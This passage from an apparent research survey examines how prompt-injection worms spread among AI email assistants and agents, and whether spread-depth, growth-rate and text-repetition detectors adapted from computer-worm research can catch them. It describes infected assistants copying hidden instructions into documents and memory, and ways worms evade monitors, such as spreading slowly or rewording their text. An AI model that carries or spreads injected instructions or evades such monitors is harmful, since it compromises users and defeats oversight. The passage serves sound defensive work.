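An injection that moves through a series of documents with one reader each produces a long chain without giving any agent an unusual fan-out. The depth of a transmission tree is the number of hops in its longest chain, and it may distinguish events that a detector can't tell apart by counting contacts. Suppose Ana's assistant sends the village hall's newsletter to 40 hirers. If the hirers only read it, the tree is a star with a depth of one. If each hirer's assistant sends it on to one other assistant, which sends it on again, the depth is three, although only Ana's assistant has contacted more than one agent.

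Depth can mislead, however, because it depends only on the longest chain. Suppose 1,000 people receive a newsletter, one of them forwards it to a friend, and three more people forward it in turn. The depth is five, but nearly everyone got the newsletter straight from the sender. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) instead uses structural virality, the average number of hops between all pairs of members in the tree.

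Ten agents form 45 pairs. In a star, the nine pairs that include the central agent are one hop apart and the other 36 are two hops apart, so the average distance is (9 × 1 + 36 × 2)/45 = 1.8 hops. In a chain, nine pairs are one hop apart, eight are two hops apart, and so on, up to the pair at the ends, which is nine hops apart. These distances add up to 165, so the average is 165/45, or about 3.7 hops.

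| Tree of ten agents | Depth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|
| Star: one agent infects the other nine | 1 | 1.8 |
| One agent infects three, and each of those infects two | 2 | 2.6 |
| Chain: each agent infects the next | 9 | 3.7 |

A star scores just under 2 however large it grows, and the newsletter with its one stray chain scores 2.02.

Both measures need the transmission tree, and a defender usually has only a log of contacts. The village hall's log of seven messages among five assistants fitted eight different trees. One was a star, with a structural virality of 1.6, and another was a chain, with a value of 2.0. These are the lowest and highest values possible for a tree of five agents, so the log did not narrow the range. Designers of worm detectors avoided this problem by building trees from contacts instead of transmissions.

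### Connections joined into graphs

*GrIDS* (Staniford-Chen, Cheung and colleagues, 1996) describes a system that looks for worms in the shape of network activity. It joins two connections into one graph if they share a computer and happen close together in time, within 30 seconds in the paper's example. The system soon discards a graph if nothing more happens. A worm keeps spreading to new computers, so its graph grows into a tree. The example rule reports any graph with more than three computers and raises an alarm at eight computers or 13 connections.

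This rule measures size, not depth. A computer that contacts seven others within half a minute sets off the same alarm as a worm that passes through eight computers one after another. The rule would therefore count the newsletter to 40 hirers as an outbreak.

The researchers ran a basic version on their local network for several weeks. They could tune it to detect a worm within seconds while raising only one or two false alarms a day, though they thought it too early to evaluate the system quantitatively. They also warned that it might miss a widespread but slow attack.

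GrIDS could follow activity across departments without collecting all the data in one place. Each department builds graphs of its own traffic and passes up a summary, which includes the number of computers, how much the graph branches, and where the activity entered and left. In the paper's example, a graph of ten computers crosses three departments, none of which sees more than five of them. A monitor one level up can combine the summaries to count the computers and estimate the depth. Companies whose agents exchange tasks could perhaps pool such summaries without sharing their logs.

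### Trees of descendants

Ellis (2010), in *Method, apparatus, and computer program product for detecting computer worms*, a patent application from 2004, described a detector that does measure depth. It builds a tree of "descendants" for each computer by going through the traffic in order:

1. The computer under examination is the root.
2. When a computer in the tree contacts one that is not, the detector adds the new computer one level below it.
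3. The detector ignores contacts from computers outside the tree and contacts with computers already in it.

A tree looks suspicious if it is too deep, has too many members, branches too much or grows too fast. The detector can build a separate tree for each kind of traffic, such as connections to one service.

Ellis also looked for receivers that turn into senders. A web server normally answers connections from other computers. If it starts making connections of the same kind to other web servers, it may have caught a worm from one of the connections it answered.

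The detector applies the tree rule to the emails in the village hall's log. Starting from Ana's assistant, it adds Ben's at 9:00, Chloe's at 9:10, Dan's at 9:30 and Ella's at 9:50, each because of a message from the one before. It ignores Ana's later messages to Chloe, Dan and Ella because their assistants are already in the tree. The depth is four, but the same emails would give a depth of four if Ana's assistant had infected all the others directly, or if there had been no infection.

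*Graph-based Worm Detection On Operational Enterprise Networks* (Ellis, Aiken and colleagues, 2006) tested the method on a year of traffic from an office building with about 400 staff. Each tree covered five minutes of traffic. For most services, two "grandchildren" (computers two levels below the root) were enough to raise an alarm. Even so, the detector raised only about 3.1 false alarms a day. Many of these came from three servers that manage logins and a scanner the company used to check its own security. Exempting those machines reduced the rate to 1.6 a day.

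Such a strict limit was practical because ordinary client-server traffic seldom forms chains. Even for the busiest service, the trees generally had fewer members at each successive level, whereas a worm's tree has more.

Email assistants don't follow this pattern. If a stranger writes to Ana's assistant, which then asks Ben's assistant about the calendar and Chloe's about the price, the chain already reaches two assistants two steps from the stranger. Email assistants also routinely send messages after receiving them. Ellis's idea might suit agents with narrower jobs, such as one that only files incoming invoices and has no reason to write to anyone.

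The depth of a tree also depends on the length of the window. The village hall's messages were ten minutes apart, so a tree that covers five minutes would never go deeper than one hop, while one that covers an hour would reach four hops even on a morning with no injection.

The traffic in the 2006 test contained no worm, so Ellis and colleagues calculated how quickly the method would have caught one. They used Zotob, a worm from 2005 that tries a random address about every 25 milliseconds. With 600 vulnerable computers among some 64,000 addresses, they expected an alarm after 1.8 seconds, when about two computers would be infected. Zotob is only a partial test of depth because, in about half of the cases, the number of computers the first victim had contacted would trigger the alarm, rather than any grandchildren.

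A version of Zotob that knew its targets in advance and never missed could infect more computers before the alarm, up to 106 by the researchers' calculation. Because of one busy login server, they had to allow as many as 78 computers at the third level of a tree, and the worm could stay below that limit undetected. Exempting the server would cut the number to about 50. Exemptions have a different effect here than they do for fan-out, because the detector could still find a worm that passed through the exempt server once it had spread to other machines.

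The researchers excluded email viruses and worms that spread through file-sharing programs from these calculations. Agent worms are more like those two kinds than like Zotob, since they use the same channels as ordinary messages.

### The size of connected groups

A monitor can also look at the network as a whole. *Hit-list worm detection and bot identification in large networks using protocol graphs* (Collins and Reiter, 2007) graphed the addresses that communicated through one protocol, such as the one for email, during a fixed period. It measured the total number of addresses and the size of the largest connected group. Both numbers were stable on a large intercontinental network, and a worm disturbed them even if it had a list of targets and never failed to connect.

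The largest group grows when a worm connects groups that otherwise had no contact. This growth is a sign of transmission, but it does not show depth, because ten computers form a group of ten whether one sent the worm to the other nine or each passed it to the next in a chain. If a company's assistants all write to one another over a day, the largest group already includes all of them, so a worm that spread through their usual messages would not make it larger.

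Stafford and Li, in *Behavior-based Worm Detectors Compared*, mixed simulated worms into recorded traffic from four networks and tested six detectors, including this one. This detector worked better against a worm that preferred nearby targets than against one that chose them at random, because the first infected several computers inside the monitored network. Against random worms, it raised the alarm after 30 to 40 outgoing connections in some tests but more than 1,000 in others, on a wireless network where people played games and shared files.

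They also tested a detector that raises an alarm if a computer receives a connection for some service and then makes connections for the same service at an unusual rate. It was the fastest of the six detectors. In the settings where it caught every random worm, no worm made more than 23 outgoing connections before being detected.

However, Stafford and Li concluded that a worm could evade all six detectors on every network if it made one connection a minute and chose addresses that were sure to respond. One message a minute is already a high rate for an email assistant, and its colleagues' addresses all work. An agent worm could therefore meet both conditions without trying to hide.

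### Larger outbreaks are deeper

Wang, Chen and Chen, in *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure*, worked out what a worm's transmission tree should look like. They assumed that an outbreak starts from one computer, that infected computers stay infected, and that each of them is equally likely to cause the next infection. The average number of hops between the first computer and the others, counting the first as zero, is then

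1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/n

where n is the number of infected computers. The result is 1.9 hops for 10 infected computers, 4.2 for 100 and 6.5 for 1,000. For 360,000, the number in the paper's simulation of the Code Red worm, it is only about 12.

Each further 2.3 hops of average depth thus requires ten times as many infections. The longest chain is longer than the average, and depth also depends on the network. The tree is shallower if a scheduler infects every agent it works with, and deeper if each agent deals with only one or two others. But if an agent worm spread roughly as the model assumes, a defender who waited for long chains would see a great many infections first.

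The model also helps explain why a few assistants caused most of the infections in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. Although every infected computer in the model is equally likely to cause the next infection, half never infect another, and in a large outbreak the fifth that infect the most others cause about 65 percent of infections. Both shares are close to those in the simulated offices, so chance and early infection could produce much of this inequality. However, the model would hardly ever produce an assistant that infected 19 of the 29 others.

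### Whether malicious content has a shape of its own

Research on how people share news can test the third premise of spread-based detection, that the record of an outbreak differs from that of ordinary sharing. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compared true and false stories on Twitter and found that the false ones spread deeper. If this were a property of falsehood itself, malicious instructions might show a similar difference that a monitor could detect.

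In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) re-examined the data. A cascade is the tree of shares that starts from one post. False stories had larger cascades than true ones, and larger cascades tend to be deeper, as larger outbreaks are in the model of Wang and colleagues. When they compared cascades of equal size, most of the differences in shape vanished.

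A monitor has to judge a tree at the size it has reached so far. If 30 agents have received a text, the monitor has to determine whether their tree differs in depth from those of harmless texts that have also reached 30 agents. If it doesn't, depth adds nothing to the count of 30, which the monitor could get without working out who passed the text to whom. A study that compared large outbreaks with small everyday exchanges would make depth look more useful than it is.

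Shape can still be useful despite this result. True and false stories spread on Twitter in the same way, as one person after another decides to share them. A mass mailing spreads differently, and the trees of ten agents above show that a star and a branching tree can have very different shapes at the same size. Juul and Ugander also re-examined an earlier comparison of videos, pictures, news and petitions, and found that the differences in shape persisted among cascades of equal size.

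Depth may therefore distinguish an outbreak from a newsletter, but probably not from a useful tip. When one OpenClaw agent recommends an add-on to another, which installs it and recommends it to a third, the tree may look the same whether the add-on is malicious or merely popular. Detecting malice would require evidence other than the tree's shape.

The shape of the spread could still help a defender decide which texts to read. *Signature metrics for accurate and automated worm detection* (Gopalan, Jamieson and colleagues, 2006) combined measures of how worms propagate with automatic fingerprints of the data that computers sent. The prototype monitored a university's traffic for three months. The method was meant for worms whose contents stay the same from one victim to the next, but some agent worms change as they spread.

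### Chains among agents

Agent worms can produce chains long enough to detect. Chains in *AgentWorm* averaged three to five hops, and some ideas in *Mind Viruses* survived ten. These chains are long by the standard of the 2006 office test, where two grandchildren in the transmission tree triggered the alarm.

But the researchers in both studies had agents meet in sequence. The coding teams of Papadopoulos and colleagues had no such sequence, and their transmission tree was close to a star. This may be partly because the researchers used a language model to write variations of each idea and kept the ones that spread best in teams where the first agent could reach everyone. An idea could spread well in those teams even if the agents that adopted it never passed it on. A monitor that waited for chains might have missed an infection of most of the team.

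When chains form, the total number of infected agents depends on how many others each one infects. If each infects one other, a chain of three hops involves four agents. If each infects two others, three full generations total 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 infected agents, and if each infects five, they total 156. One chain may reach three hops before the others do, but this helps a monitor only if it can recognise that chain among the harmless ones.

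*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives a rough idea of how far an infection would spread in an office of 30 assistants while a chain grows. With a generation interval of about ten steps and one new infection every two steps, a typical three-hop chain would take 30 steps, by which time about 15 assistants, half the office, would be infected.

Detectors for conventional worms could act sooner because they counted attempted contacts. When a newly infected computer tries to contact a third, the tree already has a depth of two, even if the attempt fails. A monitor for agents could count messages in the same way and raise an alarm after only two infections, but it would also raise one when a healthy agent consulted another agent to answer a question. To count only real transmissions, the monitor would need evidence that each agent had adopted the injected instructions, such as a change in its memory file,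 and that evidence appears only after the infection.

A detector has the least time to wait for longer chains when the group is small. If one agent in a team of six infects the other five directly, the whole team is infected at a depth of one.

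## Timing: growth, delay and the time left to respond

A monitor that cannot work out who infected whom can still count suspicious events each minute and check whether the count is growing. The faster an outbreak grows, the less time remains to respond after an alarm, and the fourth premise of spread-based detection is that enough time remains. Two computer worm outbreaks shaped research on this problem. Rohloff and Başar report in *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms* that Code Red infected over 359,000 computers in under 14 hours in 2001, and that Slammer infected more than 90 percent of 75,000 vulnerable computers in less than ten minutes in 2003.

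### Detecting the trend

*Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003), published after the Slammer worm, proposed raising an alarm when suspicious traffic grows like an epidemic, whatever its volume. Its sensors count attempts to contact unused internet addresses. Some stray traffic always reaches these addresses, so an alarm with a fixed limit goes off too often. But stray traffic rises and falls irregularly, whereas a worm's traffic at first grows by about the same percentage every minute.

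Let I(t) be the number of infected computers at time t and N the number of vulnerable ones. The model is the SI equation in discrete steps:

I(t) = (1 + α) × I(t−1) − (α/N) × I(t−1)²

α is the number of other computers each infected computer infects per step at the start. The squared term accounts for attempts to infect computers that already have the worm, and it hardly matters early on. The sensors record only a noisy count y(t), roughly proportional to the number infected. Early in an outbreak, each count should therefore be about 1 + α times the previous one.

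Zou and colleagues estimate α with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements by correcting the estimate after each one. If x is the current estimate of 1 + α, the filter does the following at every step:

1. It predicts the new count as x × y(t−1).
2. It calculates a gain, K = P × y(t−1) / (P × y(t−1)² + V), where P measures how uncertain the estimate is and V how noisy the counts are.
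3. It corrects the estimate by a share of the error: new x = x + K × (y(t) − x × y(t−1)).
4. It reduces the uncertainty: new P = (1 − K × y(t−1)) × P.

Suppose the last count was 100 and the estimated growth is 10 percent per minute, so x is 1.10. The filter predicts 110, but the sensors count 130. With a gain of 0.005, x rises by 0.005 × 20 = 0.10, to 1.20. As P falls, the same prediction error changes the estimate less. The full version also estimates the coefficient of the squared term, so x becomes a pair of numbers, one multiplying y(t−1) and the other its square.

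The filter starts when the count has exceeded a threshold for several steps in a row. The monitor then reports a worm if the estimate of α settles near a positive value, and classifies the surge as noise if the estimate settles near zero or never settles.

In a simulation of Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable computers, the sensors covered one address in 4,096 and the filter started after 128 minutes. The estimate settled between minute 199, when the worm had infected 1 percent of the computers, and minute 223, when it had infected 2 percent. An alarm would therefore have come after 3,600 to 7,200 infections. In the Slammer simulation, the estimate had settled by the time 1 percent were infected, but that took only 45 seconds, and the worm reached most of the rest within three minutes.

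The sensors also detect each infected computer late. A computer infected with the simulated Code Red made about 358 attempts a minute, so it had roughly an 8 percent chance of hitting a sensor in any given minute and went undetected for 12 minutes on average. Zou and colleagues estimate how many infected computers are still undetected by dividing the number newly detected in a minute by that chance. If the sensors have detected 1,000 infected computers and detect 80 more in the next minute, about 80/0.08 = 1,000 were still undetected, for a total of 2,000. The estimate becomes very noisy if the sensors cover few addresses. *The monitoring and early detection of Internet worms* (2005), a later paper on the same method, found that sensors must also be as widely distributed as possible to follow a worm such as Blaster, which tries addresses in sequence.

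These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were easy. Zou and colleagues scaled up the background noise from one network's records of Code Red traffic, and assumed the same noise for Slammer because they had no data. They also gave no numerical test for when an estimate has "settled". Rohloff and Başar object that the 2003 paper does not discuss how the filter's speed relates to its false alarms. Their analysis shows that, even under idealised conditions, a detector that only passively watches local addresses cannot detect a randomly scanning worm both quickly and with few false alarms.

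### From growth rate to time left

The growth rate depends on both R and the generation interval. If every infected agent infected others exactly T hours after catching the worm, the number of new cases would multiply by R every T hours. The growth rate r would then satisfy

R = e^(rT)

and cases would double every ln 2/r hours. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses this formula for two mosquito-borne viruses.

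An agent worm with an R of 4 and a generation interval of two hours grows at a rate of (ln 4)/2 = 0.69 per hour, so cases double every hour. If a monitor raises the alarm when 2 percent of a large population is infected, then under the SI model, the defender has about 5.6 hours before half is infected. With the same R and a generation interval of two days, the defender has about 5.6 days.

Generation intervals usually vary, which changes the relation between R and the growth rate r. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a general formula for any distribution of intervals. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which short intervals are common and a few are very long, the formula becomes R = 1 + rT. The worm in the example would then grow at 1.5 per hour and double every 28 minutes, because the quickest transmissions start new chains sooner.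 A monitor can measure the growth rate from counts alone, but converting it into R also requires data on how long agents take to infect one another.

### How fast containment has to be

Whether 5.6 hours is enough depends on how the defender responds. Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated responses to a worm like Code Red in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), without assuming any particular detector. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect the worm, warn the other defenders and put the response into effect. They called a response completely effective if it kept infections to 1 percent of vulnerable computers over 24 hours in 95 percent of simulated outbreaks.

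They compared "address blacklisting", which blocks all traffic from computers known to be infected, with "content filtering", which blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code. When every computer took part, blacklisting had to begin within 20 minutes of each infection, while content filtering could start as late as two hours after the outbreak began. The filter has to be updated for the worm only once, but the blacklist needs a new entry for every infected computer.

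The 20-minute limit follows from the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of other computers that each infected computer infects. At ten attempts a second, a computer infected with the simulated worm took about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim, so blocking it sooner kept R below one.

Faster worms left less time to respond. At 100 attempts a second, blacklisting had to start within three minutes, or content filtering within 18 minutes, to keep infections to 10 percent. At 1,000 attempts a second, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not react quickly enough and that the response would have to be automatic.

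Coverage mattered as much as speed. When three quarters of customer networks began content filtering after two hours, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers. When the 40 largest internet service providers did the filtering instead, it infected less than 5 percent, because most traffic passes through them. But a worm that made 100 attempts a second could still infect 18 percent when the 100 largest providers took part, however quickly they reacted, because it kept spreading along the roughly 0.3 percent of paths between networks that they didn't cover.

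A company that monitors its agents' email has this kind of gap wherever people move files themselves. It could stop every message between assistants within a minute and still miss the report that Ella sends to a friend from her phone.

### Agents do not grow like Code Red

Code Red infected thousands of computers before the filter had to make a decision. The filter took 71 one-minute readings between starting up and the point at which 1 percent of computers were infected. In an office of 30 assistants, 1 percent is less than one assistant. In the 30-assistant runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the worm had infected 28 percent of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna by step 20, and 36 to 43 percent on the other three models. One reading per step would give only 20 readings by then, which might be too few for an estimate to settle, even if the counts contained no noise.

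Timing is also erratic when few computers are infected. In Rohloff and Başar's model of Code Red, one infected computer takes about 72 minutes on average to infect a second, with an equally large standard deviation. With 100 infected computers, the average wait for the next infection is 43 seconds. Their simulated outbreaks therefore followed nearly identical curves, but chance differences at the start made them reach the halfway point hours apart. An outbreak in a small office may end while its timing still depends heavily on chance.

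The infections in those offices grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two steps, so the growth rate fell from 10 percent per step when five assistants were infected to 2.5 percent when 20 were. An estimate of α that ignored the squared term would keep falling, and the monitor might treat the outbreak as noise. The squared term can account for some of the slowdown, but Zou and colleagues found that their filter estimated the term's coefficient poorly. They also warned that worms that spread along existing connections will not always follow their model.

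How fast the worm spread depended heavily on the users' schedules. The correlation between the step at which an assistant got its first task and the step at which it became infected was 0.96. A monitor in a real office might therefore record rapid growth on a busy Tuesday and none on a Sunday, even though the worm was equally infectious on both days. A longer lull would not prove that the outbreak was over either, since one line of infection in the simulated offices resumed after 23 steps without spreading.

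The uneven pace makes it hard to choose how often to count. Zou and colleagues counted every minute for Code Red and every second for Slammer, but a defender has to choose an interval before knowing how fast a worm will spread. Zou and colleagues suggested running several estimators at once, each with a different interval. For agents, the intervals might have to range from a minute to a week.

Harmless activity can also grow exponentially. Zou and colleagues assumed that only a worm would make traffic to unused addresses grow this way, which is reasonable because nobody has a reason to contact them. That assumption does not hold for ordinary messages between agents. If 20 assistants are active at 8:00, 40 at 8:30, 80 at 9:00 and 160 at 9:30 as people arrive at work, the count doubles every half hour and α settles at a positive value. Agents that run on timers could cause sharper surges if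 several hundred check their task lists and post updates on the hour.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how fast the worm spreads. In the recorded *AgentWorm* chat, one hop took just under two minutes. At that pace, a response that took 20 minutes would come about ten hops late. An infection that travels in weekly reports leaves much more time to respond, but it also takes much longer to produce enough transmissions for a monitor to detect it.

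### What to do when the alarm sounds

Pausing messages is the quickest response, since nobody has to know which agents are infected. A partial pause gives defenders more time but doesn't stop the spread. Moore and colleagues note that Williamson's throttle could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if every computer used it, but that growth would remain exponential. The simulated Code Red doubled about every 23 minutes, so at a tenth of the speed it would double about every four hours. A complete pause would stop transmission through those messages, but it would also stop the agents' work, even if the alarm was false.

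*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a narrower restriction, called RTW-A. It tracks a sequence in which an agent writes untrusted text to a file, the software later shows the file to the model, and the model then does something risky, such as sending a message or changing its own settings. RTW-A labels the untrusted text, keeps it from returning to the model through files that the agent has written, and limits risky actions after the agent has read outside material. The paper proves that a worm cannot complete this sequence if the software enforces the rules, and reports that RTW-A blocked every attack demonstrated in the paper. The rules always apply, so they need no alarm, though a company that found them too restrictive for daily use could perhaps tighten them during a suspected outbreak. The proof depends on the labels staying with the text, and a label might be lost when a person copies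 a paragraph into a new file.

Isolating infected agents corresponds to blacklisting and has the same weakness, because the defender must find each new victim before it infects others. It is also less effective against agents than against computers, because isolating an agent does not remove what it has already written. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, disconnecting the document's author immediately after it was shared would not have stopped the document from infecting assistants for 41 steps.

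Withdrawing that document would have been closer to content filtering, because one action protects every agent that has not yet read it. A log of reads and writes can help find a document that many infected agents have read. But finding other documents with the same instructions requires searching their text, so a defender who detected the outbreak without reading any messages may still have to read them to end it. If every infected agent rewords the instructions, a filter may need a new pattern for each version. Moore and colleagues point out that content filtering in that case works no better than blacklisting.

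If a worm relies on an outside server, blocking that server affects all the infected agents at once. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested its attack without a server, and infected assistants left the instructions out of 32 percent of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65 percent at the second and third. The figures for the second and third hops come from few documents, and the test used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The server was also absent from the start, so the result only suggests what would happen if a company cut the connection during an outbreak.

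Clearing an agent's memory leaves it as susceptible as before. If each document it reads has a 24 percent chance of reinfecting it, the chance that it is reinfected within three documents is 56 percent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore concludes that resetting memory does not end an outbreak, although its researchers did not test this by resetting infected assistants and counting how many were reinfected. A reset may also miss malicious instructions stored outside the agent's memory, such as in an operating manual or a list of scheduled tasks.

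Withdrawing documents without clearing memories also fails, because infected assistants would soon write new ones. A defender therefore has to find the infected memories first, then do both while the agents are paused. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a commercial classifier flagged all 104 infected memory files in the main test and none of 104 ordinary ones. But it also wrongly flagged all 24 files to which the researchers had added legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. When they asked it instead whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user, it wrongly flagged only four of the 24 and still caught every infected file in the main test. However, it usually missed false beliefs stored without any instruction to pass them on, so after the cleanup an assistant could stop spreading the worm but still act on false beliefs the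 worm had left in its memory.

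## Repetition: matching what an agent receives with what it sends

A defender who has to read messages to clean up after an outbreak could also use them to detect it, without judging whether any message is malicious. If an agent worm copies its text from one agent to the next, the same words keep appearing in messages from different senders. A program could find the prankster's passage by comparing the three village hall emails, without understanding what the passage means. This method falls between payload inspection and spread-based detection. It doesn't work on messages the defender can't decrypt, but the defender doesn't need to know what an attack looks like.

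### Strings that many computers send to many others

Two teams built such detectors for computer worms in 2004. Singh, Estan and colleagues (2004), in *Automated Worm Fingerprinting*, describe EarlyBird, which monitored about 5,000 computers at the University of California, San Diego, for eight months. They reasoned that some part of a worm stays the same in every copy, and that harmless programs rarely send one string from many computers to many others. EarlyBird checks each packet of data as it arrives:

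1. It takes every string of 40 consecutive bytes in the packet and computes a fingerprint, a short number that is the same whenever the string is the same. To keep up with the traffic, it tracks only about one fingerprint in 64, always the same ones.
2. It counts how often each fingerprint occurs in traffic to the same kind of service, such as email or the web. These counts start again every 60 seconds.
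3. Once a string passes a threshold of three repeats, EarlyBird records how many different computers send it and how many receive it, and keeps these records for several hours.
4. It raises an alarm when both numbers pass a threshold of 30, and can then produce a filter that blocks any packet containing the string.

Counting senders and receivers separately avoids some false alarms. A message to a popular mailing list has many receivers but only two senders, the author's mail server and the server that runs the list.

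The last two steps discard nearly everything. In a typical minute, 94.5 percent of packet contents occurred only once. Within ten minutes of one recording, more than 1,000 strings had at least two senders and two receivers, but only five or six had reached 30 of each. Two of those belonged to worms, and the team put the others on a list of exceptions. With a threshold of two instead of 30, EarlyBird would have caught the Slammer worm within one second rather than taking up to five seconds, but it would also have reported about a hundred times as many strings.

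EarlyBird detected every worm outbreak reported on the main public security mailing lists during those months, including MyDoom, which spread by email. It also caught Kibvu.B, a much less active worm, after 37 infection attempts in 40 minutes. A detector that looked only for very common strings might have missed Kibvu.B.

Most of the false alarms came from standard phrases that mail and web programs attach to everything they send. Singh and colleagues found over 2,000 variants but could exempt them by rule. Spam was harder to exempt because mass mailers send it through many computers and email worms use the same channel. The third source was BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which computers pass on the pieces of a file they have downloaded. A popular file therefore spreads from many senders to many receivers, as a worm does. This is probably the most troubling case for agents, which may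 pass a useful template around an office in the same way.

Kim and Karp (2004) tried to reduce false alarms in *Autograph* by first selecting suspicious senders. Their system treats an outside computer as a scanner once it has failed to connect to more than a set number of internal addresses. For the next 24 hours, the system stores everything that computer sends. It splits this traffic into blocks, counts how many suspicious connections contain each block, and proposes the most common blocks as worm signatures.

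Autograph divides data into blocks, ending each one where a certain pattern occurs. If every block had the same length, one extra byte near the start would shift all the later boundaries, and two copies of the same worm would no longer have matching blocks. Emails pose a similar problem because two messages can contain the same passage after greetings of different lengths.

Kim and Karp report that, on real traffic from two networks, Autograph's signatures matched worms and little else. But Singh and colleagues point out that Autograph cannot catch most email worms, because they do not scan for victims. An agent worm would escape Autograph's first step, which looks for senders that scan, for the same reason. Kim and Karp did, however, design that step so that another test for suspicious senders could replace it.

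EarlyBird's settings would not suit agents either. In an office of 30 assistants, a string would have 30 senders only when nearly every assistant had sent it. The village hall's injection has three senders, including the prankster, and three receivers by the time it reaches Chloe. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch the hall's terms of hire, which all three assistants paste into their emails. The 60-second counts would have to cover days or weeks, which should be feasible because an office's email amounts to far less data than a university network's traffic. Because EarlyBird counts fingerprints, a company could look for repeats without keeping the emails.

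### Comparing a draft with its sources

A detector can also look for repetition on a single machine. Singh and colleagues mention security software that watches for a program trying to send out data it has just received. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) applies a similar idea to email assistants. Morris II copies itself into replies, so an infected reply should resemble one of the assistant's source emails unusually closely. The paper's guardrail, Virtual Donkey, checks for this resemblance.

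When the assistant has drafted an email, Virtual Donkey compares the draft with each email in the model's prompt, using three measures that researchers developed for judging translations and summaries:

- BLEU looks for runs of consecutive words that both texts share.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. "Please send the keys to Ben on Friday" and "send the spare keys on Friday" share a series of five words.
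- METEOR matches individual words and gives a lower score if the matches are scattered. It can also match different forms of a word, and synonyms.

The guardrail keeps the highest value of each measure across all the source emails. It then combines these values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃))

Training on examples sets b, w₁, w₂ and w₃. If the score reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, the guardrail warns the user, who decides whether to send the email. The guardrail is fast and needs little compute because it doesn't use a second language model.

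Cohen and colleagues built their examples from the emails of 100 employees of the energy company Enron. For each employee, an assistant wrote 50 replies using ten harmless emails as background, and 50 more with the worm in place of one of the ten. They trained the guardrail on 70 percent of the 10,000 replies and tested it on the rest. The guardrail caught every worm reply and wrongly flagged 2.8 percent of the harmless ones. A stricter threshold lowered the false positive rate to 1.5 percent and still caught every worm reply.

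They then tried worms and emails that the guardrail had not met in training:

| Test | Worm replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged if the threshold has to catch every worm reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worm, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Worm that makes the assistant write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82% |
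| Worm that adds advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 88% |
| Worms with 20 other opening texts | 98.8% | 2.6% | 49% |
| Original worm, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86% |

At the normal threshold, the guardrail worked well on the new worms but less well on the new mailbox. Catching every worm reply was much harder. In the advertising test, the guardrail missed only one or two of 1,500. A threshold low enough to catch those would have flagged 88 percent of the harmless replies, so a company would have to accept that some infected emails get through.

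The new worms also resembled the earlier ones in the behavior the guardrail measures, which is copying. The cowboy, phishing and advertising versions had different malicious tasks but kept the same instruction to copy the text. Cohen and colleagues did not test the guardrail against attackers who adapt to it.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, also found that in the main test data, every reply labelled "worm" contained one particular phrase from the worm, and no other reply did. The near-perfect scores therefore show that a detector can find copied text, but not that it can recognise a reply that would infect the next assistant.

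Xiao also corrected some of the published false positive rates. The guardrail's software had estimated them by drawing straight lines between points on a graph instead of counting the replies above the threshold. Some corrections favoured the guardrail. For a version that used only BLEU, the published rate was 50 percent, but the direct count was 1.5 percent. For the version with all three measures, the direct count was 1.9 percent.

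### Copying that users ask for

There were few harmless reasons to copy text in the Enron replies, but people often ask assistants to quote a message or fill in a standard form. Xiao tested the public version of the guardrail, DonkeyRail, on such requests. Two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote 192 harmless replies, divided equally among simple acknowledgements, paraphrases, exact quotations and replies that reused a template.

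DonkeyRail flagged none of the 96 acknowledgements and four of the 96 paraphrases, but 85 of the 96 quotations and 79 of the 96 template replies. It flagged every reply that reproduced the requested text in full. Sol reproduced the full text far more reliably than Luna, and therefore set off more false alarms, 98 to Luna's 70. If a company blocked every flagged reply, the number of tasks Sol completed would fall from 188 to 93. Half of the requests in this test asked for copying, probably far more than in a normal mailbox, so the overall rates are a poor guide to how many alarms a real office would get.

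The same study measured spread by what later agents did. A hidden instruction told an email assistant to do a small sum with a number in the incoming message and to pass the instruction on. Each of the next two assistants received a different number, so neither could get the right answer by copying an old one. A reply counted as spreading the instruction only if both assistants did the sum correctly. Sol wrote no such replies. Luna wrote 19 in 72 attempts, and DonkeyRail missed eight of them.

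The two kinds of error are hard to reduce together. Xiao raised the threshold until the guardrail flagged none of a separate set of harmless replies. On replies to new requests, it still flagged 15 of Luna's and 69 of Sol's, and it caught only one of the 19 that spread the instruction. Over two rounds of the experiment, a randomly chosen spreading reply from Luna scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. On the original test data, with its phrase-based labels, the figure was 99.8 percent.

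Better measures of similarity would solve only part of this problem. Suppose a hirer asks for Ben's phone number, and Ana's assistant copies it from an old email. Whether this breaches Ben's privacy depends on whether he agreed to share his number, but the request, the old email and the reply are the same either way. A detector that uses only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases like this. A detector that used only the text was right in half of the 128 cases, and one that also had access to the rules was right in all of them.

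### Marking which text came from an agent

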